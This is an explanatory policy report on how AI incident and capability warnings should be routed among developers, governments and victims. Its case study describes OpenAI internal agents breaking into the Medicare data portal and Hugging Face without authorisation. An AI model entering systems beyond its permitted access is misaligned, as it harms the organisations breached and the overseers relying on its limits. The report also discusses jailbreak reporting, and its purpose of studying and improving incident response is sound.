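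Under this scheme, a developer reports each precursor when its own tests first detect it, before releasing the model. The reports go to a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Pistillo and Stix chose these institutes because they have technical staff, do not compete with developers, and in most cases cannot punish them. The European Union's AI Office can, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating its testing staff from its enforcement staff. The institutes would guard a report more closely the nearer its findings came to the red line, and would classify it as a state secret if necessary.

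The zones are useful for timing reports only if the skills emerge in roughly the expected order and the tests detect them. Reporting the earliest zones would change no decision, because any current AI assistant can reason about itself and pursue a goal. It would be better to start reporting at the first zone where the recipient would act differently, such as by running its own test or asking for stronger security around the model.

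Pistillo and Stix also want national institutes to warn one another when a model reaches a precursor. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is more cautious. (AISI stood for "AI Safety Institute". The British body is now the AI Security Institute and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share and sorts it into three tiers, based on whether it is sensitive or proprietary and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or endanger national security.

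| Tier | Rule for the international network | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Preliminary safety research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once the model is out |
| "High Trust" | Do not share by default, except perhaps with a close ally | Reports of cyber incidents at developers, test results before release, early access to models, model weights |

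Test results from before a model's release are in the most restricted tier, though Pistillo and Stix want institutes to share these results with one another. Thurnherr fears that developers would stop cooperating if their competitors obtained the results, and that rival states could use the results to catch up. Both concerns are real, but if institutes share a warning only after release, another country may have no time to prepare.

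The two schemes are easier to reconcile if the institutes send the conclusion without the evidence. Intelligence agencies do this with a "tear line", a section of a secret report that gives its substance without revealing sources or methods. A full report might name the model and give the prompts, scores and protocol for a biological test. The section for foreign institutes would state only that at least one unreleased model can help with a certain step in making a weapon, and that they should run a particular known test on models in their own countries. The US government also uses the marking "REL TO" to list the countries that may receive a document.

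A tear line does not remove all the risk of sharing. There are so few frontier developers that foreign officials may guess which one built the model. Learning that a capability is possible can also encourage a rival state to pursue it. The US and British institutes could start by sharing with each other, since they have already exchanged test results, and tell the rest of the network later.

### A classified channel that runs both ways

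In most of these schemes, developers send information to governments. But governments also know things that developers need, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons and where they are stuck. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to carry classified information in both directions. Hersman, a GovAI researcher who once directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that developers design safeguards against theoretical threats because evidence about real ones stays secret.

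Companies would send the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing those models. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. The government would supply threat intelligence, secure computers and experts with security clearances, and the centre would run classified tests of frontier models. Its staff could also advise a company on whether publishing a biological dataset or result would be dangerous.

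Hersman would have the centre start with biological threats, because reporting channels for cyber threats are already better developed. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce domestic law, and rules would stop officials from punishing companies based on what they shared. Companies and government would govern the centre together.

Those rules would have to hold in a crisis. Hersman wrote the proposal a month after the government had used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, and conceded that trust was low. If a company told the centre about a dangerous capability and officials then restricted the model, the company would probably see the restriction as punishment, even if officials called it protection. The centre's charter should state whether shared information can lead to a restriction, and who would have to repeat the test first.

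Security clearances are another obstacle. Clearing company staff is slow, and only US citizens qualify. The engineers who build a model's safeguards may include many foreigners, so the people best able to use the intelligence may never see it. Hersman proposes a small core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others, and tear lines. For example, a cleared employee might learn from intelligence that a group needs help growing a particular organism, while the safeguards team would get only an instruction to block certain questions. The team could follow the instruction but could not easily judge which harmless questions it was also blocking.

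### The case against telling rivals

Information about a developer's dangerous capabilities also reveals its progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI, in which knowing more about rivals can make a disaster more likely.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill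 affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

Suppose everyone knows the leading team is ahead by a margin *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To remove the temptation, the leader lowers its safety until the two payoffs are equal, at *s* = *Δ*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity *e* of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could choose complete safety. So the danger comes from a close race that the teams know is close.

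With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when all capabilities are public. But at an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risks in the same three cases are 50%, 78% and 67%. Making capabilities public is then safer than leaving each team to know only its own, because a weak team that cannot see its rivals' capabilities cuts safety heavily even when those rivals are also weak.

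Developers test their own models, so a sharing body cannot keep them completely ignorant. It can only choose between leaving each developer's knowledge private and making it public. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the better option depends on how hostile the developers are to each other and how much they gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would reduce this hostility.

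The model describes a single race with one winner, fixed capabilities and one safety setting, and the only information in it is about capability. It leaves out jailbreak warnings, which can help a rival make its AI system safer without slowing it down much. The argument therefore applies mainly to findings about unreleased AI systems, and hardly at all to jailbreaks or badly built test environments.

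Some evidence from human behaviour suggests that position in a race affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove people to choose unsafe over safe development in a game of at least five rounds. Companies may behave differently from people in a short game.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to warn defenders publicly. A rival that sees the warning infers that the laboratory may be ahead and decides whether to speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence issue a warning, compared with 28% of other laboratories with such evidence, and the rival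 speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders and is invisible to the rival. About 31% of advanced laboratories with evidence now report it through either channel. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. These figures depend on values that Ding chose for illustration. Even without the confidential channel, voluntary warnings reduce accident risk in this model if the laboratory's only reason to give them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Large outside rewards for reporting can reverse this effect.

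News of progress can prompt rivals to act. According to Ding, OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. That case concerned a mathematical result, however, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

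An exchange among developers is not a confidential channel in Ding's sense, because the rivals are the recipients. A use restriction can stop a rival from training on the material, but the rival's executives will still know that another company is ahead. Findings about unreleased models should therefore go first to a government evaluator. Other developers' safeguards teams can receive a test to run on their own models, without the sender's name or score. The host could include the test in a regular monthly batch so that its arrival does not reveal a new discovery. This arrangement would also keep competitive information out of an exchange between rivals, which antitrust law may require.

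### Three items worked through the table

The table below applies the four questions to three cases. The deadlines are illustrative and run from when the developer's staff confirm the finding, unless a cell gives another starting point.

| | Jailbreak that works on several models | Unexpected biological capability before release | Agent that has entered a stranger's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated recipient | On-call safeguards lead at each affected developer | Head of biological testing at the national AI institute | Security contact at the organisation whose system it entered |
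| Other developers' safeguards teams | Full prompts, 24 hours | A test to run, in the next monthly batch | Short alert, 7 days; causes, 60 days |
| Cloud hosts | Full prompts if they run their own filters, 24 hours | Only a request for tighter security, if they store the model | Account and machine details, at once if the agent is still running |
| Government evaluators | Full prompts, 3 days | Full test method and results, 3 days | Causes, 60 days |
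| Security agencies | Conclusion and any evidence of attackers, 3 days | Conclusion, 3 days | Technical traces, 24 hours |
| Foreign AI institutes | Conclusion, 7 days | Conclusion to a close ally, 14 days; to others at release | Conclusion, 7 days |
| Outside researchers | Redacted examples, after the repair | Full results only to vetted specialists whom the evaluators need | Causes without the victim's name, 90 days |
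| Possible victims | Nothing | DNA makers: what to screen for, once evaluators confirm it | Everything the agent touched, 4 hours |
| The public | Notice, after the repair | Summary, at release | Summary, once the victim is secure |

**The jailbreak** gets the shortest deadline for developers because the affected models are already in use. If it produces instructions for a nerve agent, the sender includes the prompts but removes the instructions, because recipients can test their models without the instructions and a poisoner would want them most. Each recipient reports how often the jailbreak works on its own models and when it fixed them, so the others learn whether the technique is still dangerous.

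If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can improve the next version but cannot block the prompt on copies people already have. The security agency may then be the better designated recipient, since it can watch for people trying to buy the ingredients.

**The biological capability** allows slightly more time, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. But a leak would do more harm, since it could reveal both a route to a weapon and a competitor's progress. The 2024 coordinated disclosure proposal includes a similar case, in which a model designs proteins that work like those of dangerous viruses but do not resemble them. DNA makers usually screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so they could miss these designs. The evaluators need the test method and results to confirm the finding. The DNA makers need to know which functions to screen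 for, but not the prompts or the model's name. In return, they can report whether anyone has ordered something similar.

The three days should start before the developer has a polished report. It could send a one-page notice with the result, how confident it is in that result and the planned release date, and add the data later. If the evaluators cannot repeat the test before that date, the developer at least knows it would be releasing the model without an outside check.

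**The agent's intrusion** reverses the usual order because the victim, who most needs the facts, is outside the industry. The victim needs to know which accounts the agent used, when it was inside, and what it read or changed, so that staff can cancel passwords and look for further damage. They do not need to know why the agent did it, so the developer should tell them without waiting to finish its own investigation. The victim's logs may also show actions that the developer's records missed. The Australian government waited from June to September 2026 to hear about an OpenAI agent's intrusion into the country's Medicare data portal.

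If a developer can see a machine's address but not who owns it, the notice should go within the same four hours to the cyber agency of the country where the machine appears to be, with a request to find the owner.

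## When a warning reaches the wrong recipient

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, also ran a website where researchers could look up statistics on health spending. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the site and retrieved unpublished data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

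The damage was small, but the breach is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and are in Australian time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened.

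| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team first sees the email | 84 |
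| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real, and its head alerts other technology executives | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

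### Whose delay it was

Nobody seems to have known about the breach for 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but Services Australia did not. For another nine days, Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not know of it. The split between the 54 days and the 29 is approximate because 12 August is the latest date by which OpenAI had written up the breach. If its staff found the breach earlier, OpenAI went more than 29 days without telling Services Australia.

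OpenAI was responsible for the 29-day delay and the government for the nine-day one. They share responsibility for the 54 days because the agent was OpenAI's, the server was the agency's, and neither noticed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

OpenAI found the incident while searching old training and testing records, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said the 29-day delay that followed was because it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. Kwon gave the hearing much the same reason. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon saying the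 company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and to use all the right channels. OpenAI also apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

This is plausible, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It is also the most flattering explanation. The tabled documents are the government's, so they show in detail what officials did from hour to hour, but very little of what OpenAI's staff discussed in August.

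The government's nine days divide into three parts. The email sat unread for about 36 hours because the team checked that inbox once a day. Another four days passed, including a weekend, before the team confirmed the flaw. The news then took four more days to get from the agency and the Cyber Security Centre to the coordinator and the prime minister's office.

The wording of the email may have contributed. OpenAI presented it as notice of a "security vulnerability", and the cybersecurity team handled it as one by testing whether the flaw existed. That was the right response to a flaw, but the more important news was that an AI agent had entered a government system without anyone telling it to. Officials could see why that mattered without a penetration test. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*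 reached a similar view. It found that existing procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not built to recognise a new kind of incident, and that uncertainty about how new this incident was kept its wider implications from getting early attention across government.

According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing in its first email. The minister responsible said that until that day's briefing, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

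### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

The Hugging Face breach came to light in the opposite order, with the victim reporting it first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that it had detected a serious breach carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal test. Until then, the public, including other organisations that the same agents might have breached, did not know whose agents were responsible.

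It is less clear when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face privately. Later that month, Arnold and Llerena wrote that how quickly the company had alerted those affected was one of the questions still open. GovAI wants governments to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. That would help a victim that detects an intrusion but does not know whom to call.

No US state AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, though the company notified European Union authorities. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, so a national security finding could stay with an agency that has no authority over national security.

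They also suggest a way to reconcile speed with accuracy. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require the developer to send a brief notice immediately and the details after it has dealt with the incident. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia such a notice in August.

### The warning that never left the manufacturer

A much more serious failure of this kind occurred in nuclear power. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began losing cooling water. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. The event did no serious damage.

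Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, worked out what had gone wrong and saw that it could happen at other plants. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, under the mathematician John Kemeny, traced their warnings in its 1979 report, *The Need for Change*:

- **1 November 1977.** Joseph Kelly, an engineer, wrote to seven colleagues proposing that the company give its customers clearer instructions on when to leave the emergency water running. A reply from the customer service side defended the Davis-Besse operators, who had done what their training taught them.
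- **9 February 1978.** Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, wrote to the company's licensing manager. Dunn warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged its fuel, and asked for prompt action.
- **3 August 1978.** Donald Hallman, a manager in customer service, asked Bruce Karrasch, who ran the plant integration unit, to settle a technical objection. Hallman's department worried that the proposed instructions could fill the cooling system completely with water and cause other damage. Karrasch had been one of the seven people on Kelly's list nine months earlier.

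Hallman still had no written answer 237 days later, on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor there was also a Babcock & Wilcox design, and it was running at nearly full power. Its operators made the same mistake with the same kind of gauge, and about half of the core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

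The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also investigated Davis-Besse, and it did not warn the other plants either. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, kept raising concerns about the plant and finally met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry set up its own institute and a programme for screening reports from every plant.

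The comparison with Medicare has limits. A real technical disagreement also held up the warning at Babcock & Wilcox, whereas nobody at Services Australia disputed OpenAI's email. But Babcock & Wilcox's engineers were writing to people in their own company, with no rival or foreign government to worry about, and their warning still failed. Their case is therefore the better evidence that routing alone can make a warning fail, even when the people who wrote it understand the danger and want to share it.

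### Four faults and their remedies

Kelly wrote to seven people and OpenAI wrote to a public inbox, and no single person had the job of responding in either case. The remedy is a directory with a designated recipient for each class of information, a deputy, and telephone numbers for both. The host should call those numbers every few months, because people change jobs. OpenAI did have access to the Australian government. Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. But a contact at the top of a government is a poor substitute for someone on call who knows how to handle a technical warning.

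No directory can cover every organisation that an agent might break into. Warnings for unlisted victims can go through the national cyber agency, which can also assure the victims that the warnings are genuine.

A named recipient may still lack the authority to act. The cybersecurity team at Services Australia could repair the website, but it could not decide how Australia should respond to an AI company whose agent had broken into a government system. At Babcock & Wilcox, Hallman's department dealt with customers but would not send them new instructions until another unit resolved the objection, and that unit had no deadline. Each entry in the directory should therefore state what the recipient may do alone and who decides the rest.

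An exchange needs a default for handling disagreements, such as sending out the facts after a fixed period with the disagreement noted. Hallman's concern was legitimate, since a wrong instruction could have damaged a reactor. But the company could have told every customer what happened at Davis-Besse, including how the gauge had misled the operators, without first agreeing on the instruction.

Escalation rules deal with warnings whose recipient does nothing, or only part of what is needed. A time-based rule sends an unanswered item to the deputy after an hour and then to the host's duty officer. That would have helped Hallman, but it would have helped Services Australia only with the first 36 hours, because after that the team was working on the problem. The later delay called for a rule that sends a listed set of events to national officials immediately, before anyone has finished checking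 them. An AI agent's unauthorised entry into a government system belongs on that list. Some of these alerts will turn out to be wrong, so the list has to be short enough that senior officials keep reading the alerts.

The fourth fault is that no one confirms receipt of the warning. A useful confirmation comes from a named person, who restates the warning in their own words and gives a time for the next step. An automatic reply is not enough, as Barton-Cooper found when reporting a jailbreak to xAI. Restating the warning exposes misunderstandings. If someone at Services Australia had replied that the agency would look into a possible software flaw, OpenAI could have answered that its agent had already used the flaw. In the same exchange, the two sides can also agree on when either will go public. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before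 they were ready.

Receipt of a warning and action on it need separate records. Karrasch received two memos, and a delivery log would have marked both as successes. The host should keep an item open until the recipient reports a decision, even a decision to do nothing.

A clause for an agent's intrusion could combine these rules:

When a developer confirms that its agent has entered another organisation's system, it phones the designated recipient there within four hours and follows up in writing with what it knows. If it has no contact, it calls the national cyber agency. The recipient replies within one hour, restates the warning and gives a time for the next step. If no reply comes, the developer calls the deputy, and one hour later the host's duty officer. The recipient tells the national cyber coordinator within 24 hours of the call, even if staff have not finished checking. If staff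 disagree about the response, the host circulates the facts after seven days and notes the disagreement. The host closes the item only when the recipient reports a decision.

A charter binds only its members, and Services Australia would not have been one. The duties on victims would need a government directive, or an agreement that the national cyber agency will follow up, on the developer's behalf, with any victim that doesn't respond.

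### Running the Medicare case again

Only the four-hour deadline in that clause requires the developer to send a warning. The other rules, which cover a named recipient, the authority to act, escalation and confirmation, take effect once somebody has sent one. The table separates the deadline from these other rules and assumes that the agency would need two days to check the flaw, roughly as long as it took once its staff began work in September.

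| Event | What happened | With the four remedies | With the four-hour deadline as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI documents the breach | Day 54 | Day 54 | Day 54 |
| Services Australia receives the warning | Day 83 | Day 83 | Day 54 |
| Someone there reads it | Day 84 | Day 83 | Day 54 |
| The National Cyber Security Coordinator learns of it | Day 92 | Day 84 | Day 55 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | Day 88 | Day 85 | Day 56 |

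The four remedies would have cut the 92-day delay in reaching the coordinator by eight days, and the deadline would have cut it by another 29. A familiar contact in Canberra might have prompted someone at OpenAI to call in August, but by its own account the company was waiting for facts, not trying to work out whom to tell. This counts against the Frontier Model Forum's diagnosis, at least as a full explanation. A missing recipient accounts for almost all of the delay at Babcock & Wilcox after Kelly's first memo, but for less than a tenth of the delay in Australia.

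Neither set of rules covers the first 54 days, when any attacker who found the flaw could have exploited it. Shortening that period depends on OpenAI monitoring its agents as they run and on agencies monitoring their own servers. Reviewing runs afterwards is expensive. OpenAI told Australians that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips.

Australia may eventually set a legal deadline for reporting AI safety incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations, including one to consider making such reporting compulsory and time-limited. This created no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome such a duty.

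If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers a breach, a developer can avoid reporting by never searching its records. OpenAI's costly review would then have led to more than 100 awkward conversations that a less diligent company could avoid. Legislators would therefore also need to require developers to keep records of what agents do and search them at set intervals. GovAI has recommended that governments specify which data developers must preserve, but this covers only the record-keeping.

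## Keeping low-value reports from burying the useful ones

If developers had to search their agents' records regularly, they would find far more to report, and most of it would be trivial. Extra reports can make an exchange less useful even when some of them matter, because the people who read them have limited time.

Suppose a team can assess 100 items a month and receives 400, of which 20 are actionable, meaning that they could change a decision the recipient has the power to make. If the team picks items at random, it reads a quarter of them and finds about 5 of the actionable ones. If members then send another 400 items, of which only 4 are actionable, the team can read only an eighth of the 800 items and finds about 3 of the 24 actionable ones.

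With the original 400 items, the team could start with triage, a quick first look that decides which items get a full reading. If triage passes 90% of the 20 actionable items and 10% of the other 380, 18 actionable items and 38 others remain. The team can read all 56, so it finds 18 actionable items and misses 2.

Triage helps a great deal, but too many poor items can still make staff miss useful ones, because the first look also takes time. If it takes a tenth as long as a full assessment, looking at 400 items uses the time for 40 assessments and leaves enough to follow up the 56. With 800 items, the same staff could sort and follow up only about 446 that month, and they would find 12 useful ones.

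### How penalties produce too many reports

Banks must tell the authorities about transfers that look like money laundering. Regulators fine banks for missing a case (AmSouth Bank's fine was $50 million), but nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a mathematical model of what happens next. It rests on five assumptions:

1. A report carries little detail, so the government learns only whether the bank reported a transfer.
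2. The bank pays a fine for a missed case but not for a false alarm.
3. The bank is never certain whether a transfer is laundering.
4. The bank has two jobs, checking transfers and reporting them, and both cost money.
5. Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. A transfer that fails the check then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one that passes has about a 1.2% chance. If the bank reports only the failures, the government can focus on the transfers most likely to be laundering. If the bank reports every transfer, the government learns only that each has a 10% chance of being laundering, which it already knew.

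The bank will report even a transfer that passed the check if *p* × *d* × *F* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the transfer is laundering, *d* is the chance that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transfer, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of reporting. If a report costs $50, a check costs $20 and *d* is 2%, the bank reports every transfer once the fine exceeds about $205,000. If the fine is below about $16,000, checking costs the bank more than it saves. The bank checks every transfer and reports just the suspicious ones only when the fine is between those two figures.

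In Takáts's model, the government catches no more laundering when the bank reports everything than when it reports nothing. Society is then worse off than it would be with no fines, because the checks and paperwork still cost money. Takáts recommended lowering the fines and charging a small fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less informative.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts pointed out that in the United States, fines and reports rose after the Patriot Act of 2001 while prosecutions for laundering fell. That fits the model, though prosecutions can fall for other reasons. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model allows for this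 too, because moderate pressure can make a careless bank start checking its transactions.

The assumptions fit voluntary sharing among AI developers only in part.

| Assumption | Does it hold for voluntary sharing? |
|---|---|
| Reports carry little detail | Only if the founders allow it. A sender can attach prompts, success rates and doubts. |
| Firms pay only for missed cases | There is no fine. But a firm may fear blame for keeping quiet, and a host that praises members for the number of items they send rewards volume. |
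| Firms are never certain | Yes for a suspicious account, much less for a jailbreak that staff have reproduced. |
| Checking and reporting both cost money | Checking does. AI can make writing a report almost free. |
| Nobody can reconstruct what the firm knew | Partly. Investigators can rerun prompts and read logs if the firm kept them. |

Without fines, a voluntary exchange is more likely to receive too few reports than too many, at least for the reason Takáts gives. Takáts's model applies more directly to the compulsory near-miss reports that GovAI wants, especially if legislators attach large fines.

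Cheaper report-writing could make the problem worse. In the example above, if AI cut the cost of a report from $50 to $2, no fine would make the bank both check its transfers and report only the suspicious ones. Any fine high enough to justify the $20 check would also justify reporting every transfer.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

A voluntary exchange can also fill up with poor material, even without fines. CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 so that companies and government bodies could exchange signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a malicious server, directly between computers. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited it repeatedly.

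DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports what 17 participants told auditors about the programme. Eleven said the items they received lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. In an earlier audit, some participants said they often could not tell whether an item called for action or was only for information. Only 2 of 188 participants contributed anything in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018.

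The eight participants interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) had similar complaints. Some had received warnings about things that turned out to be harmless. CISA reported that the volume of shared information grew by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but the auditors could not confirm the count.

The yearly figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

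| Year | Items shared (millions) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

Single contributors account for the largest swings in AIS's volume. A federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's items in the feed open to all participants. Judging AIS by its volume would therefore be misleading, because the apparent recovery came mainly from one company.

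The audits give good evidence about why items lacked context. The software had few fields for context, and CISA restricted some of those or left them optional. The programme also had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, when the share of time its manager spent on it fell from 50% to 20%.

The audits suggest, but don't prove, that poor items drove participants away. Participants were already complaining in 2017, yet the number of participants kept rising until 2020. CISA added fields for context and a better confidence score in March 2022, and participation fell again the next year. The auditors also blamed weak recruitment. In the latest audit, they asked 135 participants for their views and only 10 replied. Those they interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users are more likely to stay and to reply.

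AIS had both problems that the Frontier Model Forum expects from a vague mandate. It received too much material without context, and too little from most potential contributors. Its subject was fairly clear, but the law's definition of an indicator included "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", and contributors did not have to say what decision an item might change. Fixes also came late, after half the participants had left. A better-staffed programme with the same mandate might still have done well.

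AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. In 2025 CISA said it had no immediate plans to close AIS, but the liability protections in the law behind the program now depend on a stopgap that ends on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law*).

### The CyberTipline

Online platforms that report to the CyberTipline are closer to Takáts's banks, because US law requires them to report the child sexual abuse material they find. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, receives the reports and passes them to police.

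*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines the reporting system from the perspectives of platforms, NCMEC and police. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises the main problems: many platforms send low-quality reports, NCMEC has struggled to quickly adopt technology that would help police triage reports, and the law limits how efficiently NCMEC and the police can work.

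Police were already known to have more reports than they could investigate. The study found that officers also do not feel able to pick the right ones. The researchers wrote in Lawfare that officers spend time on reports they later wish they had put aside, and overlook important ones that seem unimportant. More staff would help with the volume, but they would have the same difficulty choosing.

The study is good evidence of what officers experience, but it does not establish that fear of punishment makes platforms report too much. A simpler explanation for the growth in reports is the growth in social media accounts. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports had risen steadily over a decade, largely in line with the number of accounts.

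NCMEC labels some reports "informational", including those with too little detail to give police a useful lead. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Reporting by Online Platforms*, these fell from about half of all reports in 2023 (18 million) to about 22% in 2024 (4.6 million), though better reporting was not the only reason. The figures imply that the number of other reports also fell, from about 18 million to about 16 million, so police had less to sort through in 2024 but did not receive more good leads.

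### SEE-IN

The nuclear industry sorted reports much more before they reached recipients. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. INPO's engineers screen reports of events at nuclear plants, file most of them for later analysis, and send plants notices about the more important ones. A small number lead to a Significant Operating Experience Report, with recommendations that every member must address. INPO's teams check whether members have done so when they visit plants, so the recommendations are binding even though they are not law.

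AIS sent out nearly everything and left recipients to work out what mattered. Under SEE-IN, experts work that out once for the whole industry, so the plants can focus on making changes. An AI exchange could do the same, for example by turning forty reports of similar jailbreaks into a single test that every developer must run by a set date.

SEE-IN's own effect is hard to determine. American plants became safer after 1980, but regulators also tightened their rules and utilities improved training in the same period. INPO keeps much of its material confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how many important events its engineers have set aside.

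### Choosing among the remedies

The main remedies differ in who does the extra work and in how they fail.

| Remedy | Who does the work | Benefit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Contributor | Recipients can judge an item without asking questions | Busy contributors stop sending |
| Severity levels | Contributor and host | Urgent items come first | Senders exaggerate, or play down their own faults |
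| Central analyst team | Host | One reading serves every member | One mistake can hide an item from everyone |
| Subscriptions by role | Recipient | People see less that is irrelevant to their job | Nobody has subscribed to a new kind of problem |
| Feedback to contributors | Recipient | Contributors learn what is useful | Recipients do not bother, or contributors take offence |
| AI-assisted triage | Host | A fast, cheap first look | The same error affects many items |

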